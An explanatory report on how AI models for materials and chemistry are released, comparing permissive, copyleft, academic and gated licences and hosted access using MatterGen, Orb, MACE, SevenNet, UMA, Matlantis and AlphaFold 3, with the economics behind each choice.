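# Releasing AI models for materials and chemistry: open publication or industrial and laboratory partnerships

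## What a materials or chemistry model is, and what releasing one involves

AI models for materials and chemistry predict how atoms and molecules behave, or propose new molecules and crystals. Companies, universities and government laboratories build them to look for better batteries, catalysts, drugs and materials that capture carbon dioxide. Developers must decide who else may use their models. Some publish them for download, some keep them on their own servers and answer requests, and some use them only with chosen companies or laboratories. The decision affects how quickly others can check and improve a model, who profits from the materials it helps to find, and whether it could help someone make something dangerous.

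### The calculation behind the models

Electrons hold the atoms of a material together. The Schrödinger equation describes how electrons behave, but solving it exactly is impossible in practice for anything larger than a few atoms. The standard alternative is density functional theory (DFT), which works from the density of electrons at each point in space instead of tracking every electron separately, and approximates the rest. A DFT calculation takes the positions of a set of atoms and gives their total energy and the force on each one.

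Chemists can compare the energies of two crystal structures to find which is more stable. They can also move the atoms along the forces until the forces vanish, which gives the shape in which a material settles. This is called relaxation. If they instead move the atoms in tiny steps, recalculating the forces at each step, they get a molecular dynamics simulation, in which they can watch a lithium ion cross a battery material.

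The computing time for DFT grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system twice the size takes about eight times as long. Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025) write in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* that this severely limits DFT for long simulations and for structures of more than a few hundred atoms.

A learned interatomic potential predicts the energy and forces of new atomic arrangements with less computation than DFT. Its developers train it on many completed DFT calculations. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) points out that this is an unusual use of machine learning, because the underlying law is already known and the model only replaces a computationally demanding calculation.

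Meta says that its UMA model (short for Universal Models for Atoms) produces the same result as DFT about 10,000 times faster, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Meta releases new data set, AI model aimed at speeding up scientific research*. The figure is approximate because the speedup increases with the number of atoms, as UMA's running time grows only in proportion to that number. In *UMA*, Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025) describe the time needed as falling from hours to less than a second. At one hour a step, a simulation of a million steps would take 114 years. A small version of UMA runs 24 steps a second for 1,000 atoms on one high-end graphics processor, so it would finish the million steps in about half a day.

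In tests by Wood and colleagues, the energies that three versions of UMA predicted for inorganic crystals differed from DFT values by 17 to 20 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, which is about what the team considers good enough for practical use. The error was larger for the energy with which gas molecules stick to porous frameworks, the quantity that matters in carbon capture. It was around 290 to 300 thousandths of an electronvolt, against a target of 100. A model that matched DFT exactly would still repeat DFT's own errors.

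Someone also has to run the DFT calculations for the training data first. Meta and its partners ran more than 140 million calculations for the OMol25 dataset, part of UMA's training data, and Albergotti reports that they took 6 billion hours of computing. A university group that downloads the finished model doesn't have to repeat them, which is a large part of why release matters so much in this field.

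### Five kinds of model

An interatomic potential takes the position and element of each atom, sometimes with the total charge and spin, and returns the energy and the forces. One common use is finding where a carbon dioxide molecule comes to rest inside a porous material. In *Decoding local framework dynamics in the ultra-small pore MOF MIL-120(Al) CO2 sorbent* (2025), a learned potential and DFT gave identical positions. The newest potentials are universal, covering most of the periodic table. Creed, Rein and colleagues explain in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) that users can often adapt them to a new system through further training, called fine-tuning, with very little extra data.

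A generative model works in the other direction, taking a request, such as a chemical formula or a desired property, and producing a structure that may never have existed. Many use diffusion, which starts with atoms scattered at random and shifts them step by step towards a plausible crystal. A typical use is proposing new frameworks for capturing carbon dioxide.

Property predictors are simpler. They take a structure, or sometimes only a formula, and estimate one property, such as how well a crystal conducts electricity or how toxic a molecule is. Researchers use these models mostly to discard poor candidates before spending money on them.

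A synthesis planner takes a target molecule and returns one or more routes to it, each a series of reactions that starts from chemicals a laboratory can buy. Most planners work backwards from the target, an approach chemists call retrosynthesis. A drug chemist might use a planner to find a shorter route to a compound that currently takes twelve steps to make.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can operate all of these tools. A user gives the model an instruction in ordinary words, and the model sends a series of commands to other programs, then reports the results. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes one such system, which runs a complex simulation method from start to finish so that scientists without special training in the method can use it.

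### From proposal to product

The search for a new battery material shows how far these models help. A battery's electrolyte lets ions travel between the electrodes while blocking electrons, and a solid electrolyte could replace the flammable liquid used in most lithium batteries. *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for a solid electrolyte at Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory.

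They began by swapping elements in and out of known crystal structures, which gave 32.6 million candidates. This step used fixed rules and no AI. The team suggests replacing it with a generative model that could propose only structures with the requested properties.

The team then used a learned potential to relax the candidates and compare their energies with those of competing compounds, which left 589,609 predicted to be stable. Property predictors removed materials that would conduct electrons. The team checked the remaining materials with DFT and ran molecular dynamics with the potential to find those in which lithium moved easily, which left 147. Filters for cost, softness and weight reduced these to 23. The whole search took under 80 hours on about a thousand virtual machines. The filters were crude, and the team says most known solid electrolytes would have failed them.

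In the laboratory, the chemists then tried to make four compounds from the search. They ground chloride salts together, pressed them into pellets and heated them in sealed quartz, keeping everything away from moisture. Three attempts produced the same well-known material. The fourth produced a chloride of sodium, lithium and yttrium (Na₂LiYCl₆) with the predicted structure.

The new compound also conducted ions less well in testing than in simulation. At 100 °C its conductivity was about 37 times that of its sodium-only parent, but only about a fiftieth of the value simulated for room temperature, even though ions should move faster at 100 °C. Pressed powder conducts worse than the perfect simulated crystal, and only a measurement could show how much worse.

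Failed syntheses are common. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. Eight formed in the predicted structure or a close relative, and three of those were already known. In ten other cases, elements appeared to share sites that the prediction had assigned to one element each. DFT databases describe perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero, but the high temperatures used in synthesis favour disorder.

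Models can narrow this gap somewhat. One rule combined the database energies with a property predictor for disorder and a potential used to test whether atomic vibrations would destabilize a structure. It selected 11 of the 34 targets, including all eight that formed. The group derived the rule from the same 34 results, so it still needs testing on new compounds.

The battery salt needed no synthesis planner, because its makers only had to mix and heat three chlorides. Planning matters more for metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), porous crystals in which organic molecules link clusters of metal atoms, because someone has to make those molecules first. In *System of Agentic AI for the Discovery of Metal-Organic Frameworks*, Jaffrelot Inizan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to suggest the organic links and a generative model to build 259,559 frameworks from them. Allchemy, a synthesis-planning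 program, rated 93.8% of a large sample of links as possible to make, but chemists who judged some of those links blind agreed on only 40%. The team made five frameworks, and for one of them replaced the proposed molecule with a similar one they could buy.

Language models have the same weakness when they run the search themselves. In *Material Discovery Bench*, a mid-2026 test by the start-up Discovered Materials, seven models found more than 500 new materials for computer chips by calculation, but only one material came with a recipe that the graders considered worth attempting.

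Chen and colleagues were still testing their electrolyte in battery cells when they published. CALF-20, a MOF that captures carbon dioxide, is a better example of how a material becomes a product. Research on it had gone on for eight years by the time a cement plant in Vancouver was using it to capture a tonne of carbon dioxide a day, according to the University of Calgary's *UCalgary research test demonstrates value of new carbon capture technology* (2021). One student worked on adapting the recipe to make kilograms instead of grams. A typical cement plant would need about 200 tonnes of CALF-20, according to a figure on Business Wire. The German chemical company BASF (2023) later turned the laboratory recipe into a safe factory procedure and reported production of several hundred tons a year. A model of atoms contributes little at this stage, which depends on engineers, industrial equipment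 and customers.

### The parts of a release

A model is a bundle of separate things, and a developer can publish some of them and keep the rest.

| Part | What a user can do with it |
|---|---|
| Training data: the structures and results from which the model learned | Train a different model, look for gaps and errors, or reuse the DFT results directly |
| Weights: the learned numbers that make the model work | Run the model privately and as often as they like, and fine-tune it on their own data |
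| Training code | Repeat the training or change the method, given the data and enough computers |
| Code to run the model | Turn the weights into predictions and connect them to simulation software |
| Documentation | See which elements, conditions and DFT settings the model covers, and where it fails |
| Licence | Know whether they may sell products based on the model, alter it or pass it on |

Making predictions with a model requires both its weights and the code to run them. Training data can be more useful than either to a group that wants to build its own model. Developers often release these parts under different terms. Levine and colleagues released the OMol25 data under a licence that allows almost any use with credit, and the weights under a separate licence with some restrictions. Chen and colleagues pointed readers to public code, and their project also led to two provisional patent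 applications.

In everyday use, the terms for openness are applied too loosely. An open-source release, in the strict sense, includes the weights, the code and enough about the data for others to study and rebuild the model, all under terms that let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. An open-weight release guarantees only that people can download the weights. UMA is open-weight rather than open-source because its licence limits where and how people may use it. A gated download also provides the weights, but users must first give identifying details and accept terms.

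With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The user sends in a structure and receives a prediction, and the developer can see the requests, limit them or shut the service down. A company whose unpublished structures are trade secrets may not want the developer to see them. Partner-only use is more restricted. The developer works with selected companies, laboratories or governments under agreements that specify who may do what with the model and the results.

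### What each side stands to gain or lose

Publishing a model brings the laboratory that built it users, credit and free testing. The physicists who tried to make the 34 compounds took their disorder predictor and their potential from other groups' releases, and developers of such tools can now see from their failures where predictions go wrong. Berkeley Lab's *Computational Chemistry Unlocked* (2025) describes a public ranking of models on the OMol25 tests, which lets outsiders compete to improve on the originals. But the laboratory gives up exclusivity, since a competitor can use the published weights to find the same battery material and may patent it first.

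Outside users gain most when the developer releases the model's weights and data, especially users who lack the computing resources to run the density functional theory (DFT) calculations themselves. They lose if the developer keeps the model private, or if they build years of work on a hosted service that later closes or changes its terms.

Industrial partners can supply equipment that model builders usually lack. George Shimizu, whose laboratory created CALF-20, said the later tests needed "commercial scale equipment we didn't have". A company that pays for such equipment will often want an advantage over its rivals in return. Svante, the company behind the cement-plant filters, uses a MOF that only BASF manufactures commercially (BASF, *Metal-organic frameworks (MOFs)*). Publishing the underlying model could weaken a company's incentive to invest, though a good recipe or factory process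 may protect its advantage well enough.

The public gains if useful materials arrive sooner and independent scientists can check the claims made for them. It also bears a risk that the other parties may not feel directly, because some of these models are dual-use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A toxicity predictor that helps a company avoid poisonous ingredients could also help someone look for them. Albergotti reported that Meta left some data out of its release for fear of weapons use. How much a model would add to what people can already do varies greatly, for example between a potential for battery salts and a planner for toxic molecules.

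A laboratory can settle these interests in stages, beginning with partners, then opening a hosted service and later publishing the weights, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied. Waiting is also risky because another group may publish a comparable model first. The laboratory will then have lost the users and credit it could have gained by publishing earlier, and its own model will no longer be scarce.

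## Forms of release: licences, gated downloads and hosted access

A developer controls a release through the licence and the way it delivers the model. The licence sets what users may lawfully do, which often differs from what the delivery method lets them do in practice. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run them offline, even in ways the licence forbids, while a customer of a hosted service can do only what the service offers.

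### Permissive licences

Microsoft released MatterGen, a generative model for inorganic crystals, under the MIT licence. Anyone may use, change, share or sell the model as long as they include the copyright notice and licence text with each copy. Users don't have to fill in a form or agree to a list of forbidden purposes.

Microsoft Research's model card, *MatterGen*, lists some uses as out of scope: crystals with more than 20 atoms in the repeating unit, organic crystals, and crystals containing noble gases, radioactive elements or elements with an atomic number above 84. These are technical limits rather than prohibitions. Microsoft removed those elements from the training data, so the model never learned to place them.

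Microsoft invites users to retrain MatterGen. The base version proposes crystals without targeting any property. A user who wants a very stiff material, for example, can fine-tune it on labelled examples, and Microsoft recommends using at least several thousand. One outside user has posted a retrained version, *MatterGen MP-40 full checkpoint*, which runs on a modified copy of Microsoft's code. Users don't need Microsoft's permission to retrain the model, and Microsoft has no reliable way of knowing how often they do. Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, does not count MatterGen's downloads. Microsoft also lists the model in the catalogue of Azure, its cloud service, so a developer can release a model's weights openly and also offer it through a commercial service.

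Orbital Materials, a start-up that designs materials with AI, reached permissive terms in two steps. It first launched its interatomic potential, Orb, in September 2024 under its own licence, which Orbital Materials' *Pretrained models for atomic simulations* identifies as the ORB Community License Agreement. The company called this open-sourcing, but the release was not open source in the strict sense because its free terms excluded commercial use by large companies. Godwin (2025) explained in *Introducing ‘Orb’* that the model was free only for non-commercial uses and for start-ups, and Orbital Materials' *Introducing The Orb AI-based Interatomic Potential* (2024) gave an email address for questions about commercial licensing.

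The restriction lasted about a month. Orbital released the second version in October 2024 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use it commercially, and kept that licence for the third in April 2025. Apache 2.0 gives users roughly the same freedom as the MIT licence, but also expressly licenses the contributors' patents on the work. A user who sues someone over patents in the work loses that patent licence. According to Orbital Materials' *orb models*, the company dropped the first version from its software package because the second was better for every use, so the older terms now matter little.

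MatterSim, a potential from Microsoft, also moved to looser terms. Orbital described it as proprietary in September 2024 and so could not compare its speed with Orb's. The *License Information* for MatterTune, a toolkit for fine-tuning such models, now lists MatterSim under the MIT licence. A developer can loosen its terms at any time but can tighten them only for new versions, because people who already hold a copy under a permissive licence keep their rights to it.

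### Licences that bind later versions

SevenNet, a family of potentials trained partly on Samsung's computers, is licensed under the GNU General Public License, version 3 (GPLv3), according to *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The GPL also allows anyone to use, change and sell the work, but anyone who passes on a modified version must license it under the GPL too and supply the source code. Such a condition is called copyleft.

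A battery company can therefore search for electrolytes with SevenNet, improve the model on its own measurements, and keep the improved model and any electrolyte it finds to itself. The condition would affect a software company that wanted to sell a modified SevenNet inside a closed product. Its reach is less certain for weights than for ordinary programs, because the GPL defines source code as the preferred form for making changes, and it isn't obvious whether that means the weights alone or also the data and code that produced them.

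Universities often use a stricter variant. Gábor Csányi's group and its collaborators developed MACE, a widely used design for potentials. Its code is under the MIT licence, but the licences of its trained models vary. ACEsuit's *MACE*, the project's main page, lists MACE-MP-0, a potential for inorganic materials, under the MIT licence. MACE-OFF, for organic molecules, and MACE-OMAT-0, a later model for materials, are under the Academic Software License (ASL).

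The Academic Software License (ASL) is an edited version of the GPL that keeps the copyleft condition but forbids commercial use without the rights holder's consent. FAIR-DI's *Academic Software License*, a copy that a materials-data association adapted for its own software, explains that someone who merges ASL code with GPL code can use the combination internally but cannot license it to anyone else. This is because the GPL requires that everyone who receives a modified program may use it for any purpose, including business, and the ASL does not allow this.

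For a company, choosing between MACE models therefore partly means choosing between training sets. MACE-MP-0 was trained on about 1.5 million structures, and companies can build products on it without asking permission. MACE-OMAT-0 was trained on OMat24, a Meta dataset of more than 100 million structures, and companies need permission to use the model commercially. But Meta allows any use of OMat24 with credit, and Orbital trained the third version of Orb on it and released that model under Apache 2.0. A company that can't get terms for MACE-OMAT-0, or doesn't want to negotiate, can use Orb instead, so an academic licence can bring in revenue only while no comparable model is available on easier terms.

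### UMA: open data behind a gated model

Meta released UMA the same way as OMol25, with open data and restricted weights. The datasets are under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY 4.0. The weights are under Meta's own licence, the *FAIR Chemistry License v1* (2025), and users must fill in a form to download them.

Applicants must give their full legal name, date of birth and the full name of their organisation "with all corporate identifiers", without acronyms. Meta warns that mistakes may prevent access to this and other models, and that applicants can't correct the form later. Meta's *OC25* (2025), which covers a related set of catalyst models and gives the same instructions, shows the form's fields: first name, last name, date of birth, country, affiliation, a box to accept the terms, and a location taken from the applicant's IP address. That form has no field for the intended use of the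 model.

Meta offers UMA worldwide except in China, Russia, Belarus and places under comprehensive sanctions. This is a condition of the download and does not appear in the licence, which only tells users to obey the law, including trade controls. (Export law may restrict a transfer even where Meta's own terms do not.)

Everyone else may use UMA commercially, free of charge, which makes it more useful to business than MACE-OFF. ScanCode LicenseDB's *FAIR Chemistry License v1* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of licences, classifies UMA's licence as "Permissive". That label is misleading for anyone used to MIT or Apache terms, because Meta forbids many uses, including military work, warfare, espionage, "nuclear industries or applications", weapons development, illegal drugs, controlled substances, and the operation of critical infrastructure or heavy machinery.

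Much of this list seems to come from terms for general-purpose AI, since it also bans spam, fake reviews and impersonation, which a model of atomic forces cannot produce. The parts that concern chemistry are broad and name whole industries. They sit under a general ban on activities that risk death or bodily harm, so a user could argue that Meta meant only dangerous work. Still, a group studying corrosion in reactor steel, or a drug company working on a better opioid painkiller, would have good reason to ask Meta before relying on UMA.

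A licence to UMA ends on the day its holder sues Meta "or any entity" with a claim that the model, its outputs or its results infringe the holder's intellectual property. If a company patents a catalyst it found with UMA, and a competitor later finds the same catalyst with UMA and sells it, then on a plain reading the company could lose its right to use the model by suing the competitor. Meta can also revise the terms with immediate effect, as long as the new terms keep to the spirit of the current ones, and anyone who keeps using the model accepts the revision.

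Users may modify UMA and own their modifications. They may also pass on the original or a modified version if they use the same licence and include a copy of it. The licence does not require the next recipient to fill in Meta's form, so a research group could lawfully give the weights to a second group without Meta learning the second group's name. The second group would still have to respect the list of forbidden uses.

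### What Meta can see, stop and take back

Meta learns from the form who asked for the weights, if they answered truthfully, and roughly where they were. It sees nothing after the download, and states in the licence that it "does not process any information" about use of the model. This benefits a company with secret structures, because the structures never leave its own computers. But it also means that Meta would not notice if someone used UMA for a forbidden purpose, unless that person published the work or somebody reported it to Meta's email address for violations.

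Meta can stop some people from downloading a model by refusing their request or blocking their country. It can also withhold later versions, but it cannot disable a copy that someone already has.

Meta may end the agreement if a user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the weights. This is hard to enforce, because Meta would first have to discover the breach and has no technical means of confirming the deletion. The licence gives California courts sole jurisdiction over disputes, which helps against a company that does business in the United States but much less against an anonymous user abroad. Such gates give the most control over organisations that have a reputation to protect and lawyers who review contracts, though whether they prevent misuse is a separate question.

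The same limit applies when no one intends harm. The first small UMA model had what Meta calls an extensivity bug. Energy should grow in proportion to the size of a system, so two separate copies of a molecule should have twice the energy of one, but the model's predictions did not always follow this rule. Meta now tells users to choose a later version and keeps the faulty one available for reference. Meta could have quickly replaced the model for everyone on a hosted service, but with downloaded weights it depends on users to read the notice and switch.

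### Hosted access

Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, and ENEOS, a Japanese oil and energy company, launched Matlantis in 2021 as a cloud service for simulating atoms. Subscribers write their simulations in a web browser, and the service runs them with its own potential, PFP, while the provider keeps the weights.

The provider hosts the whole simulation next to the model, which is more or less unavoidable because these models are so fast and a molecular dynamics simulation needs new forces at every step. At the small UMA's 24 steps a second, a simulation would take more than three times as long if the user's computer had to send each new arrangement of atoms to a distant server and wait a tenth of a second for the round trip.

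The provider's computers therefore hold the customer's queries, starting structures, simulation programs and results, which together could reveal what the customer is trying to invent. The contract has to settle who at the provider may look at this material, how long the provider may keep it, and whether the provider may train models on it. A chemical company may accept such terms from a supplier with no interest in its market, but refuse them from a competitor or a company that partly owns one.

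In return, the customer doesn't need its own graphics processors or staff to maintain them, and gets corrections automatically. The provider can charge for use, investigate a suspicious request and close a single account. If the provider replaces the model without keeping old versions running, a customer may be unable to repeat a calculation from two years earlier.

A hosted model is harder for outsiders to check. They can test it only if the provider gives them an account and its terms allow them to publish comparisons. They also can't examine how the model works inside or retrain it to find the cause of an error.

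### How terms pass to later work

Researchers usually fine-tune these models, combine them with others, or publish data made with them, and the original licence terms can still apply after each of these steps. This causes little trouble when the licence is permissive. In April 2026, scientists at a British government laboratory and two universities adapted MACE-MP-0 to lithium fluoride and published the new weights and training data together as PSDI's *Fine-tuned MACE model for LiF* (2026). Under MACE-MP-0's MIT licence, they only have to keep the licence notice.

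Releases with mixed licence terms need more care. Stepurko and Laulainen, of the Paris company Altrove, published a dataset in November 2026 that they had to divide because of its licences. In *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026), they ran 154,875 known crystals through the potentials Orb and UMA. A potential represents each atom in a crystal as a list of numbers, called an embedding, that summarises the atom and its surroundings. The researchers averaged these lists for each crystal and trained simple property predictors on the averages. Others can use the embeddings to build their own predictors without running either potential.

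Stepurko and Laulainen put the Orb embeddings in a public collection, along with the crystal data, under Apache 2.0 and CC BY 4.0. They put the UMA embeddings in a gated collection under Meta's licence. Anyone who combines the two has to follow Meta's terms for the UMA part, including the bans on certain uses, even if they have never downloaded UMA itself.

Meta's licence may not have required this. Its conditions for sharing cover the model and "derivative works", but it doesn't specify whether an embedding, or any other output, is a derivative work. One of NVIDIA's model licences states that an output is not a derivative model. Without such a statement, the cautious choice is to apply the stricter terms, and a small company has little reason to dispute this with Meta. A developer that wants people to share results freely can state in the licence that outputs are not derivative works.

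In this case, people who use the permissively licensed Orb instead of Meta's UMA lose very little. UMA's embeddings gave better predictions than Orb's for six of the nine properties, but for five of these, including electrical band gap and stiffness, the advantage was at most 0.016 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The advantage was large only for a crystal's symmetry class, at 0.82 against 0.62. Someone who could not accept Meta's terms would be much worse off without a permissive model that performed this closely.

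Licences can also place different restrictions on models from the same research project. Wang and colleagues developed a way to remove the less useful parts of a large potential and briefly retrain the rest. Their smaller SevenNet needed only a quarter of the training data to predict energies and forces as well as a model of the same size trained from scratch, though it was worse at predicting stress. They also applied the method to MACE-MP-0, MACE-OFF, MACE-OMAT and the older eSCN, and they list the five models under four licences, MIT, ASL, GPLv3 and CC BY 4.0. A company could sell software containing the smaller MACE-MP-0 but would need consent for the smaller MACE-OFF, although the same people made both with the same code. Meta does not offer UMA for download in Beijing, where the team works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

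MatterTune keeps the licence for its toolkit separate from those of the models. The toolkit has the MIT licence, and each pretrained model that a user loads into it keeps its own, from Apache 2.0 for Orb to a non-commercial Creative Commons licence for JMP. MatterTune advises commercial users to check each model's licence. This leaves the checking to users, who may find out late in a project that their company can't use the model with the best results.

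The terms on training data also affect the models trained on it, and open data can make a restriction on weights less effective. Orbital Materials trained a recent model on OMol25 and a companion polymer dataset, which together contain more than 100 million DFT calculations. Its *OrbMol-v2* offers the weights under Apache 2.0, with no ban on military or nuclear work. SevenNet's *Pretrained models* lists 15 open datasets, several from Meta, used to train its recommended model. Both groups were free to do this because Meta's restrictions apply to its weights, not its data. Training such models takes money and skill, and they will differ from UMA in accuracy. But once one group publishes its weights, anyone can get a model similar to UMA without using Meta's gated download.

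### The forms compared

The answers below are for a user who has no separate agreement with the developer.

| Form and example | Can the user modify it? | Can the user sell results? | Can the user run it privately? | Can the developer monitor use? | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence (MatterGen, recent Orb models) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No, except by not publishing new versions |
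| Copyleft licence (SevenNet) | Yes, but modified versions passed to others must stay under the GPL | Yes | Yes | No | Only the legal right, after a breach |
| Academic licence (MACE-OFF, MACE-OMAT-0) | Yes, for non-commercial purposes | No | Yes, for non-commercial purposes | No | Only the legal right, after a breach |
| Gated download (UMA) | Yes, but copies passed to others must keep Meta's terms | Yes, outside the forbidden uses | Yes | It sees who applies, but not what they do | It can refuse applicants and demand deletion after a breach or certain lawsuits, but cannot enforce deletion remotely |
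| Hosted access (Matlantis) | Only as far as the service allows | Depends on the contract | No | Yes, within the contract | Yes, by closing the account or the service |

The largest practical difference is between UMA, whose weights users can download, and Matlantis, whose weights stay on the developer's servers. Every form of release that lets users download the weights relies on them to keep to the terms they agreed to. A developer can also combine forms, for example by hosting its newest model for paying customers and publishing an older one, or by publishing a small version and hosting a large one.

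## Deciding what to give away and what to keep

Meta gives away its OMol25 dataset, which took 6 billion core-hours to compute. At one US cent per core-hour, a low price for rented computers, that would cost $60 million. Companies that publish such work usually say they want to speed up science, and many of their researchers no doubt do, but the companies also have to justify the expense to their owners. Two ideas from economics help explain how they can.

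### Why publishing can pay

Two goods are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When printers get cheaper, people buy more ink, so a company that makes its money on ink may profit from giving printers away. The complements of an atomic model include chips, cloud computing, laboratory work and finished materials. A battery search like that of Chen and colleagues takes about 80,000 machine-hours, which someone has to pay for even if every model is free.

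In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece explained why inventors often earn less from an invention than the companies that copy it. If rivals can copy an invention easily, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the factories, sales force or repair service needed to sell it, which Teece called complementary assets. By this reasoning, a laboratory with a pilot plant and customers risks much less by publishing its model than a laboratory that owns only a model, because a rival who downloads the model still lacks the plant.

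The second idea is selective revealing, which Joachim Henkel described in *Selective Revealing in Open Innovation Processes* (2006). Henkel studied companies that build the free operating system Linux into their devices. They published some of the code they wrote, partly to get help from other developers, and kept back the parts that set their products apart. A company that builds AI models might also publish to attract staff, or to make its software the standard that other tools must work with.

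The two ideas predict different behaviour. A company that gives models away to sell something else should want as many people as possible to use good models, whoever made them, while one that reveals selectively should publish something useful and keep something better for itself.

### NVIDIA and Microsoft

NVIDIA's conduct closely fits the first prediction. It sells the graphics processors on which most of these models run, and it publishes tools that speed up atomic simulations on them. *Releases*, the change log for Meta's chemistry software, lists several additions that support NVIDIA's tools. NVIDIA also packages OpenFold3, a free model of protein shapes, for drug companies to run, although it states that it neither owns nor developed the model. Its venture arm has invested in Orbital. NVIDIA has not had to choose among developers, because a popular model increases demand for its processors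 whether it comes from Meta, Orbital or a university.

A company may earn money from a free model that it did not pay to develop. Buntz (2025) reported in *OpenFold3 debuts as Apache-licensed protein co-folding model* that Apheris, a Berlin company, launched software for running and fine-tuning OpenFold3 inside drug companies' own networks the day the model came out.

Microsoft gives away MatterGen and sells cloud computing, along with Microsoft Discovery, a paid platform on which AI agents help with research. The link between the free model and the paid services is looser here. A chemist can run MatterGen on a university's computers or on Amazon's cloud, so Microsoft gains only from users who choose its own cloud, Azure, and outsiders can't tell how many do. Discovery may matter more than the raw computing, because a company that has set up its research on one platform will find it hard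 to leave.

### Orbital

Orbital Materials (2024) said it released Orb to speed up the work of "teams around the globe". The same announcement mentioned a second model, LINUS, that the company kept for its own chemists. Kahn (2026) reported in *Orbital Industries, startup using AI to discover exotic new materials* that the company, now called Orbital Industries, still divides its work this way. It gives away a version of Orb trained on public data and keeps another, trained on its own data, for developing products.

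Orbital doesn't sell either version. Its first two products are a cooling fluid for AI chips, to go with a refrigeration system, and data-centre units that it builds off-site. The printer-and-ink explanation fits badly, because a data-centre owner won't buy more coolant just because a university can download Orb. Selective revealing fits much better, because Orbital published the version that others could most easily have matched using the same public data, and kept the version they couldn't match.

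Publishing probably helped Orbital in ways its announcement did not mention. A company of 50 people that can claim to beat Google and Microsoft will find it easier to hire and raise money. Amazon also distributes the free Orb under a partnership from December 2024.

Orbital's coolant shows how little a rival could do with the model alone. Orbital used Orb to screen hundreds of thousands of candidates, then made a family of molecules and gave them to chip companies for testing. It has found a manufacturer and plans to ship the fluid in 2027. Orbital's chief executive, Jonathan Godwin, told Kahn that this kind of work traditionally takes "10 years and $100 million" and that Orbital did it in months. A rival could repeat the screening with the free Orb model, but it would still have to make the molecules, get them through the same tests and find a manufacturer.

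Some start-ups plan instead to license their discoveries to large chemical companies such as BASF. The chemical company then owns the factory and the customer relationships, which leaves the start-up in the weak position that Teece described and gives it more reason to keep its model private. CuspAI, one of Orbital's competitors, keeps its platform, MIRA, proprietary.

### Meta and its chemistry programme in 2026

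Meta's choice is the hardest of the four to explain, because it earns its money mainly from advertising and sells no materials. It buys many chips and batteries, so better materials might eventually lower its costs, but they would lower its competitors' costs too. In *Sharing new breakthroughs and artifacts supporting molecular property prediction* (2025), Meta says that open releases speed up research and contribute to its work on more capable AI in general.

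Meta does get outside help. The OMol25 team included people from six universities, two companies and two national laboratories, according to Berkeley Lab. Outsiders also improve on Meta's models. *Radial Kernel Attention for Global Feature Exchange* (2026) compares a potential with 20 million parameters (the learned numbers) to the latest small UMA, which has 291 million, on about 200,000 polymer structures. The smaller model's force errors were 27.6% lower, but its error in total energy was only 1.7% lower, and it is a polymer model while UMA covers most of chemistry. Meta can learn from such work but has no exclusive access to it.

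The programme supports no product, so it depends on managers continuing to want it, and Meta has closed a similar one. In August 2023 it disbanded a team of about a dozen scientists who had built a language model for proteins (Fortune, 2024). Their leader, Alexander Rives, started a company, EvolutionaryScale, with several of them to continue the work. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, including some at FAIR, the chemistry team's research group, according to Neowin's *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs from FAIR and other AI divisions*.

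Meta's chemistry programme survived. In December 2025 Meta and two national laboratories released more than 6.35 million DFT calculations on polymers (*The Open Polymers 2026 (OPoly26) Dataset and Evaluations*, 2025). UMA 1.2 followed in March 2026. FAIR Chemistry's *Machine learning models for chemistry and materials science* describes it as about 50% faster than before and about 40% more accurate on the OMol25 tests. In July the team joined a network of more than 45 organisations that CuspAI set up around MIRA, according to North American Clean Energy's *CuspAI Launches ‘AI Materials Foundry’ a Global Network to Accelerate Breakthrough Discoveries*. UMA 1.2.1 was public by October.

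A group that relies on UMA would be wise to keep its own copies of the weights and data. If Meta closed the programme, the group could still use those copies, but someone other than Meta would have to pay for the next version.

### How long AlphaFold 3 stayed exclusive

A company that withholds a model keeps its advantage only until someone else builds one as good. AlphaFold 3 gives some idea of how long that takes. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, built it to predict the shapes that proteins form with other molecules, including small-molecule drugs.

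*Nature* published *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, by Abramson, Adler and colleagues, on 8 May 2024 without the model's code. Other scientists could use the model only through a website, for non-commercial work, up to ten times a day. The site did not accept new drug-like molecules, although predicting how these bind was one of the paper's main advances.

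Six days later Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues sent *Nature* a protest letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, arguing that nobody could properly check the paper's claims. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. DeepMind had published pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-ordinary language, but the group expected that turning it into a working program would take months.

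*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal allows exceptions to its rules on sharing code and considers biosecurity, among other things, when it grants them. Some readers who commented on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) defended DeepMind, and one pointed out that the company could have kept everything secret and charged for each use. This is a fair point about what the public would otherwise have had, but the complaint was that a scientific journal had published claims its own reviewer couldn't test.

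After the letter gathered more than 500 signatures, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It released the code on 11 November 2024, just inside that limit. According to Goddard's (2024) message to colleagues, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, users had to apply for the weights and wait two or three days for approval. DeepMind still forbade commercial use.

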